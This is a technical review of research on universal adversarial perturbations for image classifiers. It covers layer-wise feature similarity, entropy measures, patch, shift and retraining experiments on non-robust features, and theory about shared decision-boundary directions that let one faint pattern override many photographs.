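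The claim that photographs act as noise therefore applies only to universal perturbations. A likely reason is that a universal pattern has to work on thousands of different photographs, so the search favors signals that the network responds to in much the same way each time. A single-image perturbation only has to work on one photograph, so it can rely on that photograph's details.

### Similarity from layer to layer

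The logits show the result of the whole computation but not where the pattern's influence grows. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, looked for this in VGG19 with 100 images. Let h_i(x) be the features that layer i computes for input x. For each layer they compared two cosine similarities:

cos(h_i(x), h_i(x + d)) and cos(h_i(d), h_i(x + d))

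In the first few layers, the features of the sum were closer to the photograph's than to the pattern's. After that they were closer to the pattern's, with a similarity of around 0.75 in the later layers. For single-image perturbations, the sum's features had a similarity near 0 to the perturbation's in every layer. These perturbations noticeably changed the photograph's features only in the later layers, whereas the universal pattern affected most of the network.

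Random noise disturbed the features most at the third convolutional layer. In later layers, the features became more like the photograph's again. VGG19 can evidently suppress much of an unstructured disturbance as it passes through the network, but a universal pattern has more influence in the deeper layers.

How much the pattern changes the network's features also depends on the photograph. Zhang and colleagues separated photographs with a lot of fine detail from smoother ones and compared each photograph's features with and without the pattern. At the sixth convolutional layer, the similarity was about 0.9 for the detailed photographs and about 0 for the smooth ones. The pattern has therefore replaced most of the original response to a smooth photograph well before the end of the backbone, while the response to a detailed one may still be largely intact at the same depth.

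Later in 2021, Zhang and colleagues extended the analysis to untargeted patterns on VGG16. A convolutional layer's output has many channels, each a grid of one filter's responses across the image. The researchers averaged each grid to get one number per channel and compared the resulting lists for 100 photographs. Again, the photograph had more influence than the pattern in the first few layers, and the pattern had more in most later layers, especially the deep ones.

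The search only pushed the altered photographs' logits away from those of the originals, but as it progressed, the altered photographs' logits also became more similar to the pattern's own logits. The fooling rate rose with this similarity. GD-UAP, an older method that disturbs all layers at once, gave broadly similar results, but with less similarity to the pattern in the last few layers.

Zhang and colleagues also averaged the logits of all the altered photographs and found that the classes with the highest averages almost exactly matched the pattern's own top classes. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could occur even if every photograph kept its original class. If each altered photograph's logits were the pattern's logits plus a contribution from the photograph, those contributions would largely average out over 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes, leaving roughly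 the pattern's logits. The pattern changed the prediction to "brain coral" for 90.1% of the individual photographs, which is much better evidence that it overrides them.

### Structural similarity in VGG19

Ye and colleagues followed their dominant pattern through VGG19 with a different measure, structural similarity (SSIM), which engineers developed to judge image quality. For two grids of values u and v, the standard formula is

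SSIM(u, v) = [(2μ_u μ_v + C₁)(2σ_uv + C₂)] / [(μ_u² + μ_v² + C₁)(σ_u² + σ_v² + C₂)]

where μ_u and μ_v are the averages, σ_u² and σ_v² are the variances, σ_uv is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the denominator away from zero. The first factor in the numerator and in the denominator compares the overall levels of the two grids, and the second compares how their values vary from place to place. Software usually computes the formula in small windows and averages the results. Identical grids score 1.

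Each of VGG19's 16 convolutional layers feeds into a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. For each of the 10,000 test photographs, Ye and colleagues compared the output of every ReLU for the altered photograph with the outputs for the photograph alone and for the pattern alone. Early in the network, the altered photograph's features resembled the original's. With depth, they became steadily less like the original's and more like the pattern's, and by the 16th ReLU, where the backbone ends, they were closer to the pattern's.

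SSIM compares values at matching positions, while the channel averages on VGG16 ignore position. Both show the same shift, so the shift probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure. The exact SSIM value at any layer is harder to interpret because much of a grid can be zero after a ReLU, and two windows that contain only zeros count as a perfect match even if the inputs have nothing in common. Comparing the photograph and the pattern at the same layer is therefore safer than comparing SSIM values across layers.

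Ye and colleagues conclude that a dominant pattern works by preventing the network from extracting meaningful features from photographs. This is a fair description of the average case, but some information can survive. VGG19 puts about 7% of the altered photographs in a different class from the pattern alone. Its final layers receive only the backbone's output, so that output must still contain some trace of those photographs. Many of the other 93% may also leave a trace that is too small to change the class.

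### Entropy as a sign of concentration

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, by Bing Sun, Jun Sun and Wei Zhao, proposes that a universal pattern makes a few hidden features dominate the prediction, which many features would normally share. To test this, they treated the output values of a layer as if they were logits. If unit k (one output value of the layer) has the value a_k, the calculation is

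p_k = exp(a_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j)

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

The first line is the softmax again, and the second is the Shannon entropy of the resulting shares, which add up to 1. H is highest, at log n, when all n units are equal, and approaches zero when one unit holds nearly all of the total. Four units with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms), while 5, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.26.

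Sun, Sun and Zhao computed targeted universal patterns for seven networks and measured the entropy for clean photographs, for the same photographs with a pattern added, and for the pattern alone. They illustrate the results with six layers of ResNet50:

- In the shallow layers, the clean and altered photographs had similar entropies.
- In the middle layers, the entropy of some altered photographs was lower, but the two groups overlapped.
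- In the deep layers the groups separated clearly. The pattern alone had a much lower entropy than the clean photographs, and the altered photographs followed it.

The average difference between clean and altered photographs was 16.7% across all networks and target classes. Sun, Sun and Zhao then retrained the networks with low-entropy images as a defence.

On ResNet50, the entropy was 7.1 for clean photographs and 5.62 with a pattern added. These values fit the network's last pooling layer, whose 2,048 units allow a maximum entropy of 7.62 with natural logarithms. A layer with exp(H) equally active units has an entropy of H, so the drop is equivalent to going from about 1,210 such units to about 276. Activity is clearly more concentrated with the pattern added, but hundreds of units still contribute, so "a few features" might mean hundreds.

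The softmax also makes the measure sensitive to the overall size of the values. The values 5, 1, 1 and 1 have the same proportions as 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, but their entropy is 0.26 instead of 1.31. A pattern that made every unit five times as active would therefore lower the entropy without changing the balance between units. Dividing each value by the total instead of applying the softmax would give an entropy of 1.07 in both cases. Other researchers have traced the effect of universal patches to unusually large deep features, so a drop in softmax entropy could come from either larger features or dominance by a few units.

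The shares also have no obvious meaning in a hidden layer. In the last layer, each unit stands for a class and the classes compete, so low entropy means a confident prediction. Hidden units don't stand for competing answers, and several can be active together. Sun, Sun and Zhao nonetheless interpret low entropy in a hidden layer as the network's certainty about the features it finds there. Their appendix describes two other definitions from earlier work. One is the entropy of the class probabilities at each position in the image, and the other is the entropy of the weights that link input concepts to a class. Either could give a different result for the same pattern.

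The strongest evidence against entropy as the mechanism is in the paper's appendix. Sun, Sun and Zhao added a second goal to the search, keeping entropy high, and varied that goal's weight between 0 and 0.9. The table shows the results for ResNet50, where clean photographs have an entropy of 7.1.

| Weight on high entropy | Entropy with the pattern | Targeted success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5.62 | 76.4% |
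| 0.3 | 6.35 | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 7.07 | 75.9% |
| 0.7 | 7.16 | 69.3% |
| 0.9 | 7.43 | 56.8% |

At a weight of 0.5, the entropy was almost the same as for clean photographs, but the pattern still sent about three quarters of the photographs to the target class. At 0.9, the entropy was higher than for clean photographs, and the pattern still sent more than half to the target class. A pattern can therefore control the prediction without lowering the entropy in the measured layer. The drop in entropy looks like a common side effect of an ordinary search, though it may still be useful for finding and repairing vulnerable networks.

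The drop in entropy is also less clear for untargeted patterns. On VGG19, Sun, Sun and Zhao computed an untargeted pattern that changed 94.3% of predictions, but the entropies of clean and altered photographs were not clearly separated. They used the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues, which is known to produce near-dominant patterns on this network, so patterns from this method need not visibly change the entropy.

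### From similarity to cause

The correlations and similarities do not show which of the changed features produce the new class. Some features in a layer may resemble the pattern's without affecting the prediction, while others that differ only slightly may determine it.

These measurements also rely on the network's response to the pattern alone, an input unlike anything in its training data. As an image, the pattern would be almost black, with pixel values between −10 and 10, and no photograph contains negative values. The network's response to it may therefore not predict the pattern's effect on a photograph. Zhang and colleagues computed a pattern for VGG19 using plain white images. The network classified the pattern alone as "sea lion", the target, but gave that answer for only 0.1% of photographs with the pattern added. Comparing altered photographs with one another would avoid this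 problem. If the pattern overrides the photograph, the features for a bus plus the pattern should be close to those for a cat plus the pattern.

To test cause directly, researchers can change the hidden values and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it, they run the network on a clean input and on a corrupted one, copy a chosen hidden value from the clean run into the corrupted run, and measure how much of the original behaviour returns. A common score is

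recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the same output, such as the logit of the correct class. A score of 0 means that the copied value made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the clean result. The main risk is that the mixture of values from two runs may be unlike anything the network normally computes, so that its response says little about ordinary operation.

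Recent work has used such swaps on image networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied a vision transformer trained to count objects. It copied the middle-layer features of one object in a two-object image into the matching place in the features of a one-object image, which changed the answer from 1 to 2. The title refers to the difference between information that another program can read from a layer and information that affects the network's answer. This difference also matters for dominant patterns, because even if a program could recover the photograph's class from the end of VGG19's backbone, this wouldn't show that VGG19 was still using it. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) used matched pairs of images to intervene separately at each layer of image classifiers and study how the classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues have gone.

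No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have copied activations from a clean run into a run with a universal pattern, so there is still no direct test of which hidden features cause the override. In VGG19, each layer receives input only from the layer before it, so copying any whole layer would restore the original prediction without showing which features matter. A useful experiment would copy only some channels, and compare the effect of copying those the pattern changes most with the effect of copying an equal number chosen at random.

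The closest experiment is older and concerns only the first layer. In *Defending Against Universal Attacks Through Selective Feature Regeneration* (2019), Tejas Borkar, Felix Heide and Lina Karam ranked the first layer's filters by the sum of the absolute values of their weights. This sum is a natural measure of vulnerability because a perturbation with a limit of 10 can change a filter's output by at most 10 times the sum. They removed the perturbation's effect from only the top half of the filters. This restored most of the lost accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, to 56% for CaffeNet (a network similar to AlexNet), 68% for GoogLeNet and 67% for VGG16.

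This is causal evidence that the perturbation's effect depends heavily on a subset of the first layer's filters. In the layer-by-layer measurements, the early features still look mostly like the photograph's, but the small changes at that stage are evidently enough to start the process, since removing half of them in the first layer prevents most of the errors. However, Borkar, Heide and Karam measured accuracy rather than dominance, and their experiment doesn't identify the deeper features through which those early changes come to favor a single class.

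## Experiments that cut, shift and retrain on the pattern

Zhang and colleagues' claim that universal perturbations contain features, while photographs behave like noise to them, depends on what counts as a feature. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, and each has its own test:

- A signal can be a feature for the network, which then responds to it in much the same way wherever it appears. The test is to add the signal to many unrelated photographs.
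- It can be a feature that people recognise, such as a bird's head in a pattern that makes the network answer "bird". The test is to magnify the pattern and look at it.
- It can be a predictive feature, which helps to classify photographs that nobody has altered. The test is to train a new network on images in which the signal is the only clue to the class, and then measure its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

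Comparing logits and layers shows only how the network responds to the iguana texture. Separate tests are needed to show whether people would see an iguana in it and whether it would help find iguanas in new photographs, because a signal can pass one test and fail another.

### Searching with unrelated photographs

If photographs are only background to the pattern, a search for the pattern should work with almost any photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested this with proxy images, which are pictures from outside the network's training data. They used COCO and VOC, which are similar collections, and Places365, a collection of scenes. For comparison, they used the ImageNet photographs on which the networks had trained. Each search raised the logit of a target class, chosen in advance, until it exceeded the next highest logit by a set margin.

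On GoogLeNet, the average targeted success rate over eight target classes was 59.9% with ImageNet, 59.8% with COCO, 58.9% with VOC and 60.0% with Places365. The rate varied far more between target classes, with a standard deviation of five to eight percentage points, than between datasets. On the other four networks, the rates with VOC and Places365 were within five points of each other.

White images and Gaussian noise worked worse than photographs. If photographs acted only as noise, Gaussian noise should have worked about as well. A likely reason photographs worked better is that they contain the edges and textures that the pattern will later have to override. A white image has none, so the search can produce a pattern that any real texture would overpower. The search images therefore need some of the structure of natural pictures, but they don't need to show the network's classes.

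Choosing the target in advance also hides one influence of the search images. In searches without a target, they partly determine which class wins.

In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son argue that noise works poorly because it lacks recognisable content, so they used the pattern itself as a source of pictures. At each step they added noise to the current pattern, cut out random regions, enlarged them to full size and searched for changes that would disturb the network on these crops. Compared with the earlier search with jigsaw images, the fooling rate rose from 65.35% to 85.65% on ResNet152 but fell from 87.57% to 81.43% on GoogLeNet. The crops may not account for all of the gain on ResNet152, because the method also rotates, rescales and shuffles the pictures and gives more weight to those on which the network is hard to fool.

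Lee, Song and Son got the idea when they saw DenseNet121 classify a whole pattern as "safe" but enlarged regions of it as "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Enlarging a region changes the scale of its texture, so these labels don't show what each region contributes in its original place.

### Cutting the pattern into patches

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Sung Min Park and colleagues measured those contributions directly. They used ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, and a subset of ImageNet with ten broad classes, such as "bird", "car" and "fungus". The network classified 95.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly. All their patterns had a target class. They did not test untargeted patterns, but expected them to behave similarly because they usually make the network assign most images to a single class.

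Most of their experiments limited the total size of the pattern rather than the change to each value. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes could be at most 6.0. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, this is about 4 steps per value on the 0 to 255 scale. A total limit also lets the search concentrate the changes in a few places.

Park and colleagues took 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from each pattern, added each patch alone to test photographs, and recorded how often the network returned the target class. A patch could do well because its values were larger, so for patterns with a limit on total magnitude, they first scaled all patches to the same magnitude. The most effective patches also looked most like the target class, for example a faint bird's head in a pattern for "bird". Perturbations made for a single image had no recognisable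 regions.

The less recognisable regions still matter. In patterns with a limit of 8 on each value, Park and colleagues blanked out the weakest patches or covered them with copies of the strongest one. Both changes lowered the success rate, so the weak patches must contribute in combination with the rest.

Park and colleagues judged the patterns' likeness to the target class by eye, so this result is less certain than the success rates. They also looked at magnified patterns, whereas the network received faint ones. A blind test in which people named the class from the patch alone would be more convincing.

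*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports recognisable content in some untargeted universal perturbations for CLIP, the model that matches images with text, whereas earlier studies had generally found such content only in targeted patterns. Versions of CLIP trained on aerial and satellite pictures produced patterns that resembled those pictures. Patterns with clearer content also tended to succeed more often.

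But a network can confidently classify an image that has no recognisable content. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They repeated this many times and estimated the number of independent directions in which the images varied. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the estimate was over 130,000 of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs of one class. Much of this variety comes from the random starting points, but the network still classifies every image confidently. VGG19's near-certainty about the iguana texture is therefore very weak evidence that the texture resembles an iguana.

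### Shifting the pattern

Park and colleagues also tested whether patterns still work after a sideways or vertical shift. For each of 256 test photographs, they computed a separate perturbation towards "bird", shifted it in steps of four pixels, wrapping it around at the edges, and added it back to the same photograph. With shifts of more than eight pixels, the success rate fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes. Universal patterns of the same size stayed above chance after shifts of various lengths.

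Park and colleagues explain why a universal pattern should tolerate shifts. Suppose a pattern makes the network answer "bird" for nearly every photograph. A photograph shifted to the left is still an ordinary photograph, so adding the pattern to it also produces "bird". Shifting the sum back to the right restores the original photograph but leaves the pattern shifted to the right. If the network largely ignores position, it still answers "bird", so the shifted pattern must also work.

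This argument doesn't depend on what the pattern looks like, so it applies just as well to a meaningless texture. The shift test is good evidence that the network responds to the pattern in a general way, but not that the pattern resembles its class.

### Non-robust features and relabelled training sets

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined predictive features mathematically. In their simplest case there are two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if, for some ρ above zero,

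E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. In other words, f tends to have the same sign as the label. A feature is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the worst allowed change d to each image:

E[min over d of y · f(x + d)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero

A non-robust feature is useful, but the allowed changes to the input can remove or reverse its connection with the label. Suppose a feature f is +1 for 80% of dogs and −1 for the rest, with the proportions reversed for cats, and that the label y is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The average of y · f(x) is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the changes can move f by at most 0.1, the lowest possible average is 0.5 and the feature is robust. If they can move f by 3, the lowest possible average is −2.4 and the feature points to the wrong class. Training for accuracy alone does not favor robust features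 over non-robust ones.

To test whether real networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary network on photographs with correct labels.
2. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and pick a target class at random, for example "ship".
3. Compute a small perturbation for this photograph that makes the network answer "ship".
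4. Save the altered photograph with the label "ship", although people still see a dog.
5. Repeat this for every training photograph, train a new network on the results and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

In a second version, a fixed rule sets the target, so all dogs might be labelled "horse". A network that learned from the visible dogs would then call real dogs horses and score badly on the test. The table gives test accuracy for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and for a simplified version of ImageNet.

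| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks learned to classify real photographs by training on images that look mislabelled to people, so the perturbations must have contained information about the classes.

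Some of that information may come from robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can move it by only 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the labels, but perturbing each image towards its new label restores a little of it. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on only ten robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy with random labels, where chance is 10%, and 6.81% with labels from the fixed rule, which shows no sign of leakage. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the final CIFAR-10 figure from Ilyas and colleagues is 63.3%, which makes the leak proportionally larger. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that concern about this leakage was one of their main reasons for creating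 the fixed-rule version.

Other perturbations contain no such information. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) searched for perturbations that pushed one network towards a wrong class while keeping ten others on the right one. These perturbations succeeded 98.6% of the time on the first network but only 0.8% of the time on a newly trained one. When Nakkiran trained a network on the perturbed images, with labels assigned by a fixed rule, its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for standard perturbations of the same size. Whether a perturbation contains predictive features therefore depends on how it is found. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, and said they had never meant to claim that all perturbations rely on such features.

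Nakkiran also objected to the formal definition of non-robust features. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all real data, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the retraining results, which don't rely on the definition.

### Retraining on universal patterns

Park and colleagues repeated the random-label experiment with universal patterns instead of single-image perturbations. Generating a new pattern for every photograph would have taken too much computation, so they used one for each batch. They kept only the photographs on which the pattern worked, and cut the single-image training set to match.

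Universal patterns contain some predictive information, but very little. A new ResNet-18 trained on them reached 23.2% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, compared with 74.5% for one trained on single-image perturbations. The gap was similar with a limit of 8 on each value (26.5% and 78.7%) and on CIFAR-10 (23.3% and 64.3%). Chance is 10% in all these cases, and a ResNet-18 whose hidden layers stay random exceeds 30% when only its last layer is trained.

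Repeated use of the same patterns could have caused the low score, but adding more distinct patterns raised it only slightly. To see when the information disappears, Park and colleagues varied the number of images that each perturbation had to serve:

| Images per perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test accuracy after retraining | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

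The decline isn't perfectly steady, but most of the information is gone by 32 images. Searching for a perturbation that works for two images at once apparently changes the kind of perturbation found, rather than just splitting a fixed amount of change between the images. If the change were only split, a perturbation of size 6.0 for two images should be about as informative as one of size 3.0 for a single image. But the single-image perturbations of size 3.0 gave 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for pairs.

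Making the images more alike helped only a little. Accuracy was 23.9% when each pattern had to work on photographs of one broad class, and 27.1% when it had to work on one original ImageNet class, such as one breed of dog.

Park and colleagues also checked for leaked robust features, using the patterns with a limit of 8 on each value. When they assigned the new labels by a fixed rule, so that robust features pointed to the wrong class, accuracy fell from 26.5% to 19.1%. They then trained linear classifiers on the relabelled images, using hidden features from other networks. Accuracy was 35.0% with features from a separately trained ordinary network and 22.3% with features from an adversarially trained network, which had learned from deliberately perturbed images with correct labels.

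They conclude that robust features leak in but don't account for all the predictive information. The 19.1% is the best evidence for this, because leakage would have pushed accuracy below chance. The 22.3% shows that the leak may be substantial.

Researchers also magnified a universal pattern for "bird". Its success rate on ordinary networks rose, but the adversarially trained network didn't respond at any magnification. The pattern therefore seems to rely mainly on non-robust features, even though people can see a bird's head in it. This contradicts the common assumption that non-robust features always look like noise.

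No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the retraining experiment with universal patterns, so the evidence for the low accuracy comes from one group's work with two ten-class datasets.

### Looking more like a bird, with less information about birds

The universal patterns look more like their class than single-image perturbations do, but a network learns less about the class from them. Both results make sense if the two kinds of perturbation differ in how many cues they use. A perturbation for a single dog photograph can exploit whatever is easiest to push towards "bird", perhaps the colour of the background or a patch of fur that could pass for feathers. Thousands of such perturbations use many different cues, and a network that learns these cues can find some of them in most photographs of real birds.

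A universal pattern can't rely on the details of any one photograph, so the search for one keeps the few signals that work against every background and repeats them strongly enough for people to notice. A network trained on these patterns may learn little more about birds than one style of head, which doesn't help much when a real bird is flying or facing away.

The patterns' lack of variety supports this explanation. Separate searches for the same class gave patterns that looked alike. When Park and colleagues penalised similarity in the hidden features, the search mostly rearranged the same motifs. The patterns became more varied only when the researchers trained a network to distinguish the original ImageNet classes and targeted these one at a time. One then showed the outline of a chicken and another an ostrich's neck.

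The five almost perpendicular patterns that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for GoogLeNet may have been less diverse than their cosine similarities suggest. Two patterns with the same motif in different places can have a cosine similarity near zero, even if the network responds to both in the same way.

The resemblance to birds probably doesn't itself cause the loss of information. The patterns had already lost most of their predictive information with 16 images per perturbation, when accuracy had fallen to 34.3%, but they looked clearly like birds only from about 64 images onwards.

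### Later disputes about predictive features

Whether a feature is predictive can also depend on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made images that contained only the non-robust features of an ordinary classifier and trained several kinds of network on them. They scored each method as a fraction of its accuracy with natural images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, ordinary training with labels scored 0.645, while a diffusion model, which learns without labels by removing noise from pictures, scored 0.141. With images that contained robust features, the scores were 0.880 and 0.861.

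Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, much like a trigger planted in the training data. However, they extracted these features from a classifier trained with labels, which may have favoured that kind of training. They also did not test universal patterns.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain the retraining results differently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more hidden features than a layer has dimensions only if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Suppose 50 unrelated features each overlap with the "bird" direction by 0.1, and a perturbation raises each of them by 0.2. This adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 to the apparent bird signal, although no bird feature is present. On this view, a new network can learn from the altered images because they contain combinations of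 signals that are useful in their own right.

Gorton and Lewis tested the link between overlap and vulnerability in small models that represented 100 features with 20 hidden units. Greater overlap generally made these models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They could measure overlap only indirectly in ResNet18, but adversarial training appeared to reduce it too. They did not run the retraining experiment themselves.

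Superposition would explain why single-image perturbations look like noise, since they would be mixtures of many unrelated features. It less easily explains why a universal pattern contains a visible bird's head. Perhaps the unrelated features are too sensitive to the rest of the photograph to work across many photographs, so a search for a universal pattern has to rely more on features of the target class.

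## Theory of why one direction and a few classes win

Two facts about dominant patterns still need an explanation. A pattern that changes each colour value by at most 10 overrides a photograph whose values range from 0 to 255, and the network then assigns most of the altered photographs to one class, often an unlikely one such as "brain coral".

### Small changes that add up

Simple arithmetic explains part of the pattern's strength. Suppose a classifier has no hidden layers and computes each class's score by multiplying every input value by a weight and adding up the products. Like VGG19, it has 150,528 inputs, here scaled from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. A pattern can raise every input that has a positive weight by 10/255 and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of these changes raises the score, and together they add

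150,528 × 0.01 × 10/255 ≈ 59

A photograph's values vary much more, but they don't line up with the weights. If each value deviates from its average independently, with a standard deviation of 0.25, most of the deviations cancel in the sum. What remains is typically about

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 1

The effect on the score of changes that match the weights grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of unrelated changes grows only with its square root, which is 388 here. Random noise of the same size as the pattern would therefore shift the score by only about 0.15.

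The same arithmetic lets a fixed pattern override the photograph. Suppose the classifier has 1,000 classes whose weights have unrelated signs. A pattern built for one class raises that class's score by 59 and changes each of the other scores by about 0.15, while the photograph's own contributions differ by only a few points between classes. The pattern's class therefore wins for almost every photograph, and also when the pattern is the only input. But a pattern built for any of the other classes would work equally well, so the example doesn't explain why "brain coral" should win more often than "teapot".

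The example also ignores the correlation between real pixels, since neighbouring points in a photograph usually have similar colours. Suppose the values deviate together in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, and the weights within each block share a sign. The photograph then has only 196 independent parts, and its typical contribution rises from 1 to about 27. The pattern still adds 59, but some photographs would now outweigh it, particularly those with high contrast.

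Networks also aren't linear. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues tested how much this matters in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019). They removed the activation functions (such as ReLU) from trained networks and replaced max-pooling with averaging, which reduces each network to one list of weights per class. From the signs of these weights, they built a pattern for each class, designed to push photographs out of it. They then added each pattern to photographs of its class and ran them through the original network. With each pixel value changed by at most 10, the patterns fooled the networks on 34–52% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the network, compared with 8–10% for random noise.

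On VGG16, the fooling rate was 46% with one linear approximation for all photographs and 96% when Gupta and colleagues made a separate one around each photograph. The single approximation thus captures much of the vulnerability, but it misses about half of what an attacker can do by following the network's response to each photograph. These rates are for patterns made for one class at a time, so they don't show whether the network assigned the photographs to a common class.

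### Boundaries that face the same way

A decision boundary is the set of inputs for which two classes tie for the highest score. The smallest perturbation that changes a photograph's class meets the nearest boundary at a right angle, so its direction gives the boundary's orientation at that point. In their original paper on universal perturbations, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used these directions to compare the boundaries around many photographs.

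They computed the smallest perturbation for each photograph on the network CaffeNet, scaled all of them to the same length, and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds the direction that accounts for as much as possible of a set of vectors, then the direction that accounts for as much as possible of the remainder, and so on. The first few directions accounted for far more than they would in a set of random vectors. The perturbations therefore lie mostly in a shared subspace of relatively few dimensions.

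Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector from the subspace of the first 100 directions and added it to photographs they hadn't used to find the subspace. It fooled the network on nearly 38% of them. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space fooled it on about 10%, and a universal perturbation from their search fooled it on 85%. The shared subspace accounts for part of the effect, and the search adds the rest by finding an especially effective direction.

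Their argument from size supports the same conclusion. All three vectors had a length of 2,000 (the square root of the sum of the squared values), while a typical photograph has a length of about 50,000. A random vector would need a length of about 20,000 to fool most photographs. If the boundaries around different photographs faced in unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would also need a length of about 20,000.

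In a follow-up, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the idea into two theorems. The simpler one treats the boundary near each photograph as flat and takes the distance to it as the unit of length. If the shortest routes to the boundaries all lie in a subspace of m dimensions, there is a vector no longer than

√(e m) / δ

(with e ≈ 2.718) such that adding or subtracting it changes the class of at least a share 1 − δ of the photographs.

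For deep networks, m is typically larger than the number of classes. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.15, the formula gives 348 times the distance to the boundary. The ImageNet figures imply a distance of roughly 50, so the theorem guarantees success for 85% of photographs only at a length of about 18,000, which is hardly better than a random vector. The bound may be loose, but it does not explain why a length of 2,000 is enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also concluded that flat boundaries don't fully account for the vulnerability.

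The theorem allows the vector to be added or subtracted because one sign alone may fool only half of the inputs. Suppose two classes are equally common and separated by one flat boundary. A vector that carries class A inputs across the boundary pushes class B inputs further into their own side, so the fooling rate is 50%. The dominance ratio is still 100%, because every input ends up in class B.

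The other theorem uses the curvature of the class boundary. Take a flat slice through the input space that contains the photograph, and suppose that within this slice the region of its class fits inside a disc of radius 100, with the photograph one unit from the edge. Moving at right angles to the shortest path to the edge leaves the disc after about 14 units, whereas moving parallel to a flat boundary would never cross it. Moving in the opposite direction leaves the disc after the same distance, so the vector no longer needs a different sign for different photographs.

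If 1/κ is the radius of the disc, and the boundaries around most photographs bend like this along most directions of a shared m-dimensional subspace, a universal perturbation exists with a length of roughly

1/(κ√m) + 1/√κ

The more sharply a decision boundary curves towards the photographs, the shorter the perturbation needed to cross it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that the boundaries of deep networks do bend towards the photographs along shared directions.

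A result from Gupta and colleagues fits this less well. In a small network for handwritten digits, they fitted planes to the boundaries between pairs of classes, and 38 of 81 boundaries were close to flat (the plane explained at least 90% of the variation). After adversarial training, none were, yet the network was much harder to fool. A random vector from the five leading directions of its single-image perturbations fooled it on 1.7% of test images, compared with 36% for the ordinary network. So boundaries that are far from flat do not by themselves make a network vulnerable. The two results can both be right, because the theorem requires boundaries to bend in a particular way and along the same directions for most inputs. A poor fit to a plane doesn't show that either condition holds.

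### Directions tied to a class

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, linked the shared directions to particular classes. Without such a link, boundaries could face the same way and still lead to hundreds of different classes, and a perturbation would then fool the network without dominating it.

For each class, they moved images from other classes just up to its boundary and measured how the boundary curved there. They averaged these measurements over the images and picked the directions with the strongest curvature. Then they added increasing amounts of each direction to ordinary images. Directions in which the boundary curved towards the images pushed the images into the class, and directions with the opposite curvature pushed them out.

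One direction for a CIFAR-10 network looks like faint diamond-shaped stripes. When Jetley and colleagues added it to a picture of a deer, the network classified the picture as "frog", and it did the same for other pictures. Subtracting the stripes also produced "frog", though the stripes don't look like a frog to people.

The class score behaved almost like a sum:

F(x) ≈ G(s) + H(rest of x)

where s is the amount of the direction in the image. If this holds, dominance follows easily. Suppose that the frog score is between 12 points behind and 5 points ahead of its nearest rival, depending on the image. A pattern that raises G by 15 without helping the rivals then produces "frog" every time. The linear example works for the same reason, but here G can be a curve that rises in both directions.

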